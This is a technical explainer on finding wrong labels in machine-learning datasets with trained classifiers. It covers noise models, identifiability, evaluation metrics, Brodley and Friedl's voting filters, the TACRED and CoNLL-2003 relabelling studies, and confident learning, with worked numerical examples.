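# Finding annotation errors with trained classifiers: the main methods, their assumptions and their failures

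## What an annotation error is and how a classifier can reveal one

Annotation error detection is the search for wrong labels in a dataset that people or programs have already labelled. Most machine-learning systems that sort things into categories learn from such data, which might be photographs labelled with the animal they show, film reviews marked positive or negative, or names in news stories marked as people, places or organisations. Developers train a model on one part of the data and measure its performance on another, the test set. A wrong label in the training part makes the model more likely to make mistakes, and one in the test set causes a right answer to be counted as wrong. Wrong labels are common. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, put the share at around 2%, and sometimes above 5%, in several well-known text datasets.

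People could find most of these errors by checking every label, but large datasets hold hundreds of thousands of labels or more. It takes less work to use a trained model to flag suspicious labels and have people check only those. This works to the extent that a mismatch between the model's prediction and a label is evidence that the label is wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how the errors got into the data.

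### Wrong labels and their near relations

An instance is one item in the dataset, such as an image, a sentence, a word or a scanned page. The dataset has a fixed list of classes, and annotation guidelines describe what belongs in each. The *given label* is the label that the dataset records for an instance, right or wrong. The *true label* is the correct label under the dataset's own criteria. An *annotation error* is a given label that differs from the true label, so a tomato labelled "vegetable" is not an error if the guidelines class tomatoes as vegetables. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (Peters, Hashemi and Rae, 2023) uses a working version of this definition, in which a label is an error if an expert auditor judges that it violates the guidelines.

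Nobody observes the true label directly. The auditor's verdict is a second measurement, though usually a better one. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, stress that the truth behind a label can be unknown or contested, and that a single truth may not exist. They also point out that people can sometimes recognise an error without knowing the right answer. For example, someone who cannot name the tree in a photograph can still see that the label "strawberry" is wrong.

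The simplest annotation error is a slip. In CoNLL-2003, a collection of news stories with names marked by type, annotators labeled the South African city of Durban as a person. There is only one right label, and anyone who reads the sentence can correct the mistake.

Annotation errors are harder to identify when the guideline is unclear. RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents, was released without category definitions, and cheques appear under both "budget" and "invoice". Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had to write a rule about cheques before they could call either label wrong. Without a rule, we can only call the labels inconsistent, meaning that annotators labelled similar instances differently where the guideline left the choice open.

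Some instances fit none of the available classes. One interviewee in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) described a class list from the United States that did not include trams. An annotator using that list has no correct label for a tram.

Then there are ambiguous instances, for which at least two labels are valid. Klie and colleagues give the sentence "They were visiting relatives", where "visiting" can be a verb or an adjective. Choosing one is neither correct nor incorrect. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) draws the same line between errors, which are labels given for invalid reasons such as misread instructions, and human label variation, where different annotators give different labels that are all valid. (Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" for something else, namely instructions that give annotators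 too little information. When the instance itself gives too little, as a badly blurred photograph might, they speak of "impossibility".)

These cases need different remedies. A slip needs a new label, an unclear guideline needs a rule and another round of annotation, an item that fits no existing class, such as a tram, needs a new class, and an ambiguous sentence may need two labels. A classifier can disagree with the given label in all four cases, and the disagreement looks the same in each, so the list of suspicious labels usually contains a mixture of them.

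### Disagreement as evidence

A classifier is a program that takes an instance and returns a class. Most classifiers in this field first compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turn the logits into predicted probabilities that add up to one. The usual conversion, softmax, raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. If a photograph gets logits of 4 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox", the predicted probabilities are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the predicted class is "cat".

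Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to lower its average *cross-entropy loss* on the given labels. The loss on one instance is minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the given label. For the photograph above, the loss is 0.07 if it is labelled "cat" and 3.07 if it is labelled "dog".

All the methods fit a model to the given labels, then treat its disagreement with a label as evidence against that label. A model trained on data that contains errors can still expose them because it uses the same parameters for every instance. If 990 of 1,000 similar photographs are labelled "cat" and ten are labelled "dog", training lowers the average loss by raising the probability of "cat" for photographs of that kind, so the ten labelled "dog" end up with a high loss.

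One can measure the disagreement by whether the predicted class differs from the given label, by the predicted probability of the given label, or by the loss. Probability and loss rank instances in the same order, since the loss rises whenever the probability falls. Another measure, the *logit margin*, is the logit of the given label minus the highest logit of any other class. For the photograph above, it is 1 − 4 = −3 under the label "dog" and 4 − 1 = 3 under the label "cat". With three or more classes, the margin can rank instances differently from probability and loss, because it uses only the highest of the other logits.

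A flexible model can also memorise wrong labels. If it trains for long enough on a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", it may come to give "dog" a high probability for that one photograph, and its prediction will no longer disagree with the label. The standard protection is *cross-validation*, which splits the dataset into, say, ten parts, trains a model on nine of them, records its predictions for the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been predicted. Every instance then has an *out-of-sample prediction*, which comes from a model that was not trained on it. Another family of methods trains once on the whole dataset and relies on the early stages of training, before the model starts to memorise.

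Cross-validation does not fix two other weaknesses, which Peters and colleagues describe. A model may give a correct label a low probability because the instance is complex or unusual and the model is not good enough. And if annotators consistently misread the same kind of instance in the same way, a model trained on their labels learns the misreading, so its predictions agree with the wrong labels. Larson and Leach state that the predictions are informative only if most of the labels are correct.

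### How true labels turn into given labels

Every detection method assumes something, openly or not, about the *error process*, the account of how true labels turn into given labels. In its general form the error process is a table of probabilities for each instance *x*:

$$T_{ij}(x) = P(\text{given label} = j \mid \text{true label} = i,\ \text{instance} = x)$$

With *K* classes, the table has *K* rows and *K* columns. The diagonal entries are the chances that the given label is right, and the other entries are the chances of each kind of error.

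In the simplest version, *uniform noise*, every instance has the same chance of a wrong label, and every wrong class is equally likely. A faulty script that overwrites a random 5% of the labels with another class chosen at random produces this noise. With ten classes, each entry on the diagonal is then 0.95 and each of the others is about 0.0056.

Under *class-conditional noise*, the chance of an error depends only on the instance's true class. Suppose that annotators label one wolf in five "husky", whatever the photograph looks like, and never label a husky "wolf". The table is still the same for every instance, so *K*² constants describe it completely (100 for ten classes).

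Under *instance-dependent noise*, the table changes from one instance to the next. For example, annotators almost never mislabel a sharp close-up of a wolf but mislabel a distant wolf in falling snow half the time. This noise is much harder to handle because, as *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) explains, the *K*² constants become *K*² functions of the input, and an input in object recognition may consist of ten thousand to a million numbers.

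Statisticians use other names for the same three processes. Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, call them noise "completely at random", "at random" and "not at random", and they mention errors near the boundary between two classes as a typical case of the last. These errors are hard to detect because the classifier is unsure near the boundary anyway, and a difficult instance with a correct label looks much like a mislabelled one. Scattered errors are easier to detect because the similar instances around them are labelled correctly.

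Klie and colleagues observe that people's mistakes vary with the actual label, whereas errors that a program inserts at random do not, which often makes the inserted errors easy to spot. Frénay and Kabán wrote in 2014 that the literature had not established if and when each process is the most realistic.

### What the labels alone leave open

One might hope to learn the error process from the data and skip the assumptions. With a single label per instance, that is impossible. Take 1,000 photographs so alike that no classifier can tell them apart, and suppose that 700 carry the label "cat" and 300 the label "dog". Here are three accounts of what happened:

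| What is in the photographs | Cats labelled "dog" | Dogs labelled "cat" | Resulting "cat" labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cats | 30% | none to mislabel | 700 | 300 |
| 700 cats, 300 dogs | 0% | 0% | 700 | 0 |
| 700 cats, 300 dogs | 10% | 23.3% | 700 | 140 |

The all-cats account and the bottom row come from a numerical example in Liu (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*. All three fit the recorded labels perfectly, and they put the number of errors at 300, none and 140. The algebra behind this is short:

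$$P(\text{given} = j \mid x) = \sum_i T_{ij}(x)\, P(\text{true} = i \mid x)$$

A classifier trained on the given labels estimates the left-hand side, here 0.7 for "cat". The right-hand side is two unknowns multiplied together. More photographs of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.7 more precise but would not help separate the two factors. The problem remains with more classes. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives a three-class case in which two quite different pairs of factors both produce label frequencies of 25%, 45% and 30%.

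Extra labels for each instance help. If the pile holds 700 recognisable cats and 300 recognisable dogs, three annotators who label every photograph independently and make no mistakes will always agree. If all the animals are cats and each annotator independently mislabels 30% of them, the three agree on only about 37% of the photographs (0.7³ + 0.3³). Liu proves that three independent labels per instance are enough to recover the error process, provided that they are informative, which means roughly that the rows of the table *T* are not blends of one another. One or two labels are not enough. Without the condition that the labels are informative, Nguyen and colleagues arrive at a requirement of 2*C* − 1 labels per instance for *C* classes, which is three for two classes and 1,999 for a thousand.

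Both proofs recover the classes only up to a swap of names, so we still have to assume that annotators who write "cat" are usually looking at a cat. Repeated labels also do not distinguish slips from ambiguity. If each photograph supports both readings, and each annotator picks "cat" seven times in ten for good reasons, three annotators will agree 37% of the time, just as they did with slips. To tell which it is, someone has to look at the photographs and judge whether the annotators who wrote "dog" had a valid reason. This problem is acute in datasets about the meaning of sentences.

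Most datasets record only one label per instance. Frénay and Kabán report that some authors consider detection impossible without assumptions, and the example supports this view. Most methods assume, in some form, that the most common label among similar instances is correct. Under this assumption, all 1,000 photographs show cats and the 300 "dog" labels are suspect. If the photographs actually show 700 cats and 300 dogs, all correctly labelled, the method is wrong about all 300. If the bottom row of the table is true, 70 of the suspect labels are wrong and 230 are correct, and the method misses the 70 dogs labelled "cat". Nguyen and colleagues similarly criticise the common rule of treating low-loss instances as clean, because it tends to exclude correctly labelled but difficult instances near the boundaries, which are informative for training.

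### Flaggers, scorers and how to grade them

Klie and colleagues divide the methods into *flaggers*, which mark each instance as an error or not, and *scorers*, which give each instance a score used to rank it for review. Adding a threshold turns a scorer into a flagger. The distinction matters mainly for evaluation, because flags and rankings need different measures.

The two basic measures for a flagger are *precision*, the share of flagged instances that are errors, and *recall*, the share of all errors that the method flags. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, and low recall leaves errors in the data. For a scorer, one usually fixes a *review budget*, the number or share of instances that people will check from the top of the ranking down. The *miss rate* is the share of all errors ranked below that cutoff, or one minus recall.

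*Average precision* measures the quality of a whole ranking without fixing the number of instances to check. It is the mean of the precision values at each position where an error appears. If a list of ten instances has errors in positions 1, 3 and 6, the precision at those positions is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average precision is about 0.72.

With a budget of three, reviewers of the same short list find two of the three errors, so precision and recall are both 2/3. The two are always equal when the budget equals the number of errors, because both then divide the number of errors found by the same number. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) evaluates methods at this budget and reports the miss rate. A perfect ranking has a miss rate of zero. In a dataset with 3% errors, a random ranking would miss about 97% of them.

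A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are real errors, depends heavily on how rare errors are. It can be low even when the detector catches most errors and flags few correct labels. Suppose 3% of a dataset's 10,000 labels are wrong, and a detector catches 90% of the 300 errors but also flags 5% of the 9,700 correct labels. It flags 270 errors and 485 correct labels, so only 36% of its 755 flags are real errors. Its precision would be 15% if 1% of the labels were wrong, and 67% if 10% were.

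Whether 36% is good depends on how the flagged labels are used. The detector would help reviewers a great deal, because they would find 270 errors in the 755 flagged labels but only about 23 in 755 labels chosen at random. But in a dataset with two classes, a program that automatically reversed every flagged label would fix 270 errors and create 485 new ones, raising the number of wrong labels from 300 to 515.

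This arithmetic is also why Klie and colleagues advise against a popular measure, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots recall against the share of correct labels that the detector flags. The detector above, with 90% recall and 5% of correct labels flagged, would sit close to the ideal corner of the plot, although nearly two thirds of its flags are false.

Recall is hard to measure when cleaning a real dataset because the total number of errors is unknown. Klie and colleagues suggest that experts carefully annotate a subset and estimate recall from that. At an error rate of 3%, a random sample of 500 labels would contain only about 15 errors, so the estimate would be rough. Researchers who test new methods often use synthetic noise, which consists of errors that a program inserts into a clean dataset. They then know every error, but they measure recall only on the inserted errors,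 which can be much easier to find than the ones people make.

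## Voting among several classifiers: Brodley and Friedl's filters

A classifier sometimes contradicts a correct label by mistake. To separate its mistakes from the annotators', one can train several kinds of classifiers and check whether they contradict the same labels. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, turned this idea into two flaggers that researchers still use. They adapted the idea from regression analysis, where statisticians look for outliers, points that lie far from a fitted model. A point can be an outlier for one model and fit another well, so they searched for instances that would be outliers in any model.

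### The majority filter and the consensus filter

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose several learning algorithms. Brodley and Friedl used three: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the label of the most similar training instance) and a linear classifier.
2. Run cross-validation with each algorithm, so that every instance gets one out-of-sample prediction per algorithm. They split the data into four parts.
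3. Count the predictions that differ from the given label. The *majority filter* flags the instance if more than half of them differ, and the *consensus filter* flags it only if all of them do.
4. Remove the flagged instances and train the final classifier on the rest.

Both filters can flag a label even when the classifiers disagree about the right answer. If a photograph labelled "fox" gets the predictions "cat", "dog" and "cat", both filters flag it. If exactly one of the three predictions is "fox", only the majority filter flags it.

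Step 4 deletes the flagged instances without a human check, so each false flag removes a correct training example. Brodley and Friedl worried most about exceptions, which are correctly labelled instances that break the general pattern. The consensus filter keeps an exception if at least one of the algorithms learns it.

### What voting gains when mistakes are independent

Suppose that each of three classifiers contradicts a correct label 20% of the time and a wrong label 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority filter flags a correct label when two or three classifiers contradict it:

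$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

The majority filter misses an error when at least two of the three classifiers fail to contradict the wrong label. Each fails 20% of the time, so the filter misses 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of errors, which is also the share of correct labels it flags. The consensus filter flags only 0.2³ = 0.8% of correct labels, but it misses 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of errors.

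For *m* classifiers that each contradict a label with probability *p*, the chance of a majority flag is

$$\sum_{j>m/2} \binom{m}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{m-j}$$

and the chance of a consensus flag is *p* to the power *m*. In a dataset of 10,000 labels, 300 of them wrong, the three classifiers would give these results:

| Rule | Errors flagged | Correct labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 240 | 1,940 | 11% |
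| Majority, independent mistakes | 269 | 1,009 | 21% |
| Consensus, independent mistakes | 154 | 78 | 66% |
| Either filter, identical mistakes | 240 | 1,940 | 11% |

The bottom row shows the opposite extreme, where the three classifiers contradict exactly the same labels. Voting then flags the same labels as any one of them would alone.

Majority voting also needs classifiers that are right more often than not. If each of three independent classifiers contradicted only 40% of the wrong labels, which is plausible when the errors are subtle, a majority vote would catch about 35% of them, less than a single classifier would catch.

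### The experiments of 1999

Brodley and Friedl tested the filters on five datasets in which they expected labelling errors. The first, which had prompted the research, contains satellite measurements of vegetation at 3,398 places, each labelled as one of 11 types of land cover. The other four contain records of credit card applications, small patches of road images, small patches of outdoor scenes, and days in an Australian bush region graded by the severity of fires.

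They asked experts which classes people tend to confuse and inserted errors only between those, for example between grassland and wooded grassland. At a noise level of 20%, each instance of a confusable class had a 20% chance of getting the other label. The levels ran from 0 to 40%, and each result is an average over ten runs. At the 20% level the filters performed as follows:

| Dataset | Correct labels discarded: majority | Correct labels discarded: consensus | Errors missed: majority | Errors missed: consensus |
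|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover | 20% | 7% | 18% | 42% |
| Credit | 25% | 7% | 32% | 59% |
| Road images | 30% | 13% | 28% | 41% |
| Outdoor scenes | 8% | 1% | 18% | 33% |
| Fire severity | 36% | 21% | 21% | 36% |

The trade-off goes in the direction the arithmetic predicts. On the land-cover data, 20% noise lowered a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy from 87.3% to 76.5%. Majority filtering brought it back to 85.0% and consensus filtering to 82.8%. The majority filter did better on average, so Brodley and Friedl concluded that keeping wrong labels did more harm in these datasets than discarding correct ones. But they recommended the consensus filter when data are scarce.

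Neither filter was precise. At the 5% noise level on the land-cover data, the majority filter discarded 569 instances, including 101 of the 106 inserted errors (18% precision), and the consensus filter discarded 266, including 92 of the errors (35% precision). The true figures may be somewhat higher, because every original label was counted as correct.

A filter can appear to work while failing, as happened with the fire data. Before Brodley and Friedl inserted any errors, the majority filter removed about 95% of the days with a fire, leaving 49 of 972 on average, yet the decision tree's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 70.6%. Roughly 70% of the days had no fire, so a classifier that almost always predicts "no fire" scores about that well. Brodley and Friedl suspected that the weather measurements were not enough to distinguish the grades of severity, or that the grades were too subjective to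 learn. In either case, the gain in accuracy is not evidence that the discarded labels were wrong.

### Why classifiers make the same mistakes

The land-cover results allow a rough test of whether the classifiers make mistakes independently. At the 5% noise level, the three classifiers trained on unfiltered data were wrong on 16%, 23% and 17% of the test instances. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong together on about 0.6% of instances, and at least two on about 9%. The consensus filter discarded 6% of the correct labels and the majority filter 16%. Errors in the original labels may explain part of the gap, but the tenfold difference for the consensus filter suggests that the classifiers often failed on the same instances.

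The method assumes that the classifiers make mistakes on different examples, but training them on the same data makes shared mistakes more likely. They all use the same features, so none of them can separate two classes that the features do not distinguish. They also learn from the same few examples of any rare type, and from the same labels, including any systematic errors. If annotators label 60% of the wolves photographed in snow "husky", a unanimous vote will tend to flag the 40% that are labelled correctly.

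*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), a theoretical paper about choosing between models, shows that a consensus is wrong only where at least half of the voters share an error, so having many voters does no harm if their biases differ. The paper also proves that label noise can produce a shared bias when it turns one class into another more often than the reverse.

Using different algorithms makes the classifiers' errors somewhat more independent. *Label Noise Cleaning with an Adaptive Ensemble Method* (2020) notes that ensemble members built with the same algorithm draw similar boundaries between the classes. Using more accurate models may not have the same effect, at least with large language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate ones give the same wrong answers more often.

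### TACRED: 49 models choose what people review

Researchers can also use voting to choose which labels people check. *TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020) did this for TACRED, a collection of about 106,000 sentences. Crowd workers had labelled the relation between two highlighted phrases in each sentence, such as a person working for a company or living in a city. About 80% of the sentences are labelled "no relation".

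Alt and colleagues could not afford to have experts check every instance, so they ran 49 models on the development set (used for tuning) and the test set, and selected the instances where at least half of the models contradicted the given label. As a control group, they randomly drew up to 20 instances per relation from those that at least 39 models had classified correctly. Trained annotators then chose a label for each instance from a list that included the given label and the models' predictions, without being told which was which.

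The annotators changed 960 of the 1,923 contested labels in the test set (49.9%) and 1,610 in the development set (52.1%). In the control groups, they changed 8.9% and 8.1%, respectively. One crowd worker, for instance, had labeled a man as living in Havana because police had arrested him at the airport there.

So contested labels were wrong far more often than uncontested ones, but about half of them were right. Some sentences are hard for models. Even after the corrections, the most common prediction of the 49 models differed from the new label in 1,017 of the 2,350 test instances reviewed. In 646 of these, the models predicted "no relation" although the sentence expressed one, often explicitly. Alt and colleagues point out that models trained mostly on "no relation" examples tend to predict it, a bias that all 49 could share. In another 96 cases, the models made an inference that the guidelines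 forbid, such as counting an organisation's spokesperson among its top members.

Alt and colleagues suggest that the crowd workers also found the contested sentences hard. Such noise is instance-dependent, and a vote count cannot separate the mislabeled sentences from those that are hard but correctly labeled.

After the corrections, the models' average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on the relation task rose from 62.1 to 70.1. The choice of which labels to review favoured a rise, because reviewers looked mainly at labels that counted against the models and left in place nearly all those that wrongly counted in their favour.

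There may be many remaining errors. In *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) had crowd workers re-annotate the whole dataset and found that 23.9% of the labels were incorrect. The contested instances made up 12% of the test set. If the test set has a similar error rate, about half of its errors would lie outside the contested group even if every contested label were wrong. This comparison is approximate because the two teams used different annotators and procedures.

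### CoNLL-2003: weaker models on purpose

Reiss, Xu and colleagues (2020) came upon the method by accident in *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus*. They wanted to know which names in the CoNLL-2003 news stories had been mislabeled by the 16 systems in the original 2003 competition. When they read the cases where the systems' output differed from the dataset, they found that the dataset's label was wrong in about a third of them.

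The competition outputs did not cover the training set, so Reiss and colleagues built two more ensembles of 17 models each. Both ensembles used the language model BERT to turn words into lists of numbers. To make the models in each ensemble differ, the researchers compressed these lists in 16 random ways and trained a simple classifier on each version, plus one on the full lists. They trained one ensemble on the training set alone and the other with ten-fold cross-validation over the whole dataset.

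They also kept the models well below the best accuracy of the time. Accuracy here means agreement with the given labels, including the wrong ones, so a model that closely reproduces the dataset flags few labels. The ensembles flagged 22.6% of the labels in the test set but only 4.5% in the training set. Cross-validation did not fix this, because its random split gave the models examples from the same months as the articles they had to label. This made them more accurate, and the researchers wrote that "Better accuracy led to worse results." However, more of the flags from weaker models are false. In the training set, 34% of the flags were real errors, compared with 23% elsewhere.

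Reviewers started with the labels that every model contradicted and moved down the list until fewer than 20% of the flags were errors. The ensembles flagged 3,182 of 35,089 labels, and 850 of the flagged labels (27%) were wrong. While reading the surrounding text, the reviewers found 470 more errors that no ensemble had flagged. The ensembles' recall was therefore at most 64%, and it may be lower because nobody searched the documents without flags. The test set alone had 421 wrong labels, about the number of mistakes that the best models of 2020 seemed to make on it.

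The overlap between the ensembles is evidence of how independent they were. In the development and test sets, the two BERT ensembles shared 82% of their flags (labels on both lists as a share of labels on either), but only 55% of their confirmed errors. For the 2003 systems and the first BERT ensemble, the figures were 52% and 25%. Unless reviewers judged the same label differently on different lists, the ensembles overlapped more in their false alarms than in the errors they found. Adding a different kind of ensemble uncovered errors that the others had missed.

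### Ensembles in 2026

Brodley and Friedl's rules remain in use with newer models. In *Mislabel Identification Using Transfer Learning-Based Ensemble Method*, Islam, Kim and Dutta (2026) applied both filters with five image-recognition networks and ten-fold cross-validation. A network could vote only if its predicted probability passed a threshold. On the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method flagged about 751 labels. On inspection, some of the flagged images were ambiguous or of poor quality rather than mislabeled. In tests with inserted errors, the method found up to 100% of them. The five networks differ in design, but all were first trained on the same photograph collection, ImageNet, which could also lead them to make the same mistakes.

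An ensemble can also give its members unequal votes. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (Ali, Kang and Seneviratne, 2026) combined eight detectors, some based on predicted probabilities and others on neighbours or outliers. A small neural network set their weights from 19 properties of the dataset, such as its size and class balance. Across eight datasets with inserted errors, the combination did about as well overall as confident learning, which needs only one model's predicted probabilities. It did better on some datasets, but on one about chess positions it did worse at every noise level. Ali and colleagues explain that the probability-based detectors already worked about as well as possible on that dataset, so the other detectors mostly added noise.

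## Confident learning and the errors in ten benchmark test sets

The simplest way to find errors with one classifier is to flag every label that differs from its predicted class. This rule treats all classes alike, although a classifier may tend to give high probabilities to one class and low ones to another. Confident learning compares each probability with the typical probability for that class. It also estimates how many labels are wrong, so the user knows when to stop flagging. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang developed the method for any number of classes in *Confident Learning* (2019), building on Rank Pruning, a two-class method described in *Learning with Confident Examples* (2017).

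### From probabilities to flags

The method needs the given labels and, for every instance, an out-of-sample predicted probability for each class. Any type of classifier will do. Northcutt and colleagues usually used four-fold cross-validation, though Pickler and colleagues point out that this is a design choice and not a requirement. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold for class *j* is the mean predicted probability of *j* among the instances that carry the label *j*.
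2. For each instance, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the one with the highest probability. If there are none, leave the instance out.
3. Count the results in a matrix *C*, with a row for each given label and a column for each class found in step 2. The off-diagonal entries are suspected errors.
4. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of instances with that given label, then divide by the size of the dataset.
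5. Use the scaled matrix to decide how many labels to flag, and the probabilities to decide which.

In symbols, with *n* instances of which *n*ᵢ carry the label *i*, step 4 is

$$\hat Q_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}} \cdot \frac{n_i}{n}$$

The matrix *Q* estimates the joint distribution of given and true labels, meaning the share of the dataset with each combination of the two. Its off-diagonal entries add up to the estimated share of wrong labels.

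For step 5, *pruning by class* adds up the estimated errors for each given label and flags that many of its instances, starting with those that have the lowest predicted probability for that label. *Pruning by noise rate* treats each pair of classes separately. If *Q* implies that ten photographs labelled "dog" are really foxes, this method flags the ten "dog" photographs whose probability of "fox" exceeds their probability of "dog" by the most. One can also flag only the instances that both methods select, or skip step 4 and flag the instances in the off-diagonal cells of *C*.

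Here is a small example with two classes, A and B, and four instances labelled as each:

| Instance | Given label | p(A) | p(B) | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.95 | 0.05 | A |
| 2 | A | 0.85 | 0.15 | A |
| 3 | A | 0.45 | 0.55 | not counted |
| 4 | A | 0.15 | 0.85 | B |
| 5 | B | 0.10 | 0.90 | B |
| 6 | B | 0.20 | 0.80 | B |
| 7 | B | 0.25 | 0.75 | B |
| 8 | B | 0.65 | 0.35 | A |

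The threshold for A is the mean of 0.95, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.15, which is 0.60. The threshold for B is the mean of 0.90, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.35, which is 0.70. Instance 3 reaches neither, so the count matrix covers only seven instances:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row adds up to 3, but four instances carry the label A, so step 4 multiplies the row by 4/3, which gives 2.67 and 1.33. The second row already adds up to 4. The estimated number of errors is therefore 1.33 + 1, or about 2.3 of the eight labels. In effect, the scaling treats the uncounted instance as one third of an error, because one third of the counted A labels look wrong.

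That rounds to one error in each row, and both pruning rules flag instances 4 and 8. Plain disagreement would also flag instance 3, since 0.55 is more than 0.45. Confident learning does not count it because 0.55 is below 0.70, the average probability of class B among instances labelled B.

### What the theorems require

Northcutt and colleagues assume class-conditional noise, which they find reasonable because a leopard in ImageNet is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub". This is a good argument against uniform noise, but the assumption also requires all leopards to be equally likely to be mislabelled, which the example does not show.

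The theorems behind confident learning start from an ideal classifier, whose probabilities for an instance are exactly the rates at which instances of its true class receive each label. Suppose that a dataset holds 100 wolves and 100 huskies, and that annotators label 20 of the wolves "husky" and all the huskies correctly. The ideal classifier gives every wolf 0.8 for "wolf" and 0.2 for "husky", and every husky 1 for "husky". The threshold for "wolf" is then 0.8. The threshold for "husky" is about 0.87, the mean over 100 huskies at 1 and 20 mislabelled wolves at 0.2. The mislabelled wolves all reach the "wolf" threshold and fall below the "husky" one, so the count matrix records exactly those 20 as errors.

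*Confident Learning* proves that this always happens with an ideal classifier if two conditions hold for every class. For example, a wolf must be more likely to receive the label "wolf" than an animal of any other class is, and more likely to receive "wolf" than any other label. Another theorem drops the second condition and allows the probability to be wrong for every instance and class, provided that each probability stays on the same side of its threshold as the ideal one and no instance reaches two thresholds.

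The room for error is the gap between the ideal probability and the threshold. MIT's *Advanced Confident Learning* (2024), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of an ideal probability of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.6, where the classifier's estimate can be a third too low without changing the count. A gap that wide requires many wrong labels, because the correctly labelled instances of a class all have the same ideal probability and only the mislabelled ones pull the mean below it. In this example, at least a third of the labels in the class must be wrong. If 3% are wrong, the threshold is at most 0.03 below the ideal probability, and few classifiers are that accurate on every instance. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about datasets with few errors.

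The condition fails if the wolves' probabilities of "wolf" scatter evenly around 0.8 instead of all equalling it. About half of the 20 mislabelled wolves then fall just short of the threshold, and the method leaves them out. The "husky" row of the count matrix now holds 100 huskies and ten wolves. Scaling it to 120 gives an estimate of about 11 errors, whereas plain disagreement would have flagged all 20.

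The theorems also do not remove the ambiguity of having only one label per instance. If a classifier gives each of the 1,000 indistinguishable photographs 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", the thresholds for the two classes are also 0.7 and 0.3. Every photograph reaches both thresholds, so the rule for ties assigns them all to "cat", and the method reports all 300 "dog" labels as errors, whichever animals the photographs show. An ideal classifier would distinguish the cats from the dogs, but one cannot tell from the given labels whether a classifier is ideal.

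### Why each class has its own threshold

The thresholds help most when a classifier is more confident about some classes than others, as often happens when one class is much larger. In the Amazon product reviews that Northcutt and colleagues used, 79% of the labels are five stars, 12% are three stars and 9% are one star. A classifier trained on them could well learn to favour five stars. Suppose reviews labelled five stars get an average probability of 0.90 for five stars, and reviews labelled one star get an average of only 0.40 for one star.

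Suppose a classifier gives a review labelled one star a probability of 0.45 for one star and 0.55 for five stars. Plain disagreement flags the label because five stars is more probable, but confident learning counts it as correct. This is because 0.45 is above the average one-star probability for reviews labelled one star, and 0.55 is far below the average five-star probability for reviews labelled five stars. If the same review were labelled five stars, plain disagreement would not flag the label, but confident learning would count it as an error.

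More generally, if a classifier inflates all its probabilities for one class by the same factor or amount, the threshold for that class rises equally, so the same instances meet it. Plain disagreement fails in this case because, with enough inflation, the classifier assigns every instance to the inflated class.

### Where the counts go wrong

A class threshold cannot correct a distortion in the model's predictions that varies within the class. The linear model that Northcutt and colleagues trained on the Amazon reviews represented each text as an average over its words, and it handled sarcasm badly. One of the reviews it most confidently flagged as mislabeled was a one-star review reading "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", for which it proposed five stars. Changing the five-star threshold would not fix this, because the model scores sarcastic reviews like sincere praise.

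Confident learning can miss instance-dependent errors even when the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Suppose that 80 of the 100 wolves are sharp close-ups, which annotators always label correctly, and 20 are distant animals in falling snow, half of which they label "husky". There are also 100 correctly labelled huskies. A classifier that has learned these rates perfectly gives the close-ups a probability of 1 for "wolf" and the distant wolves 0.5 for each label. Both thresholds are then about 0.95, which none of the distant wolves reaches, so the method estimates an error rate of zero, although ten labels are wrong.

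This pattern is plausible in practice. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a clear one, and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) calls instance-dependent noise the more realistic setting. In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025), researchers used a language model to generate label errors ten times. The same instances were repeatedly mislabeled, and a classifier trained on the data tended to be most uncertain about them. Confident learning is most likely to leave such uncertain instances uncounted.

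Rare classes are a problem because their thresholds are calculated from few instances and can be very low. Suppose a dataset has only a handful of photographs labelled "dingo", and the classifier gives them an average probability of 0.05 for that label, which becomes the "dingo" threshold. A photograph labelled "dog" has a probability of 0.85 for "dog" and 0.08 for "dingo". If the "dog" threshold is 0.90, the photograph meets only the "dingo" threshold, so the matrix counts it as a dingo mislabelled as a dog. The current software removes flags where the prediction is close to the given label, so it would not flag this photograph, but the false count would remain in the matrix.

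Ali and colleagues note that confident learning's results vary considerably with the dataset and the type of noise. Larson and Leach found that confident learning underestimated the error rate in RVL-CDIP, a dataset of scanned documents, by a factor of two to six.

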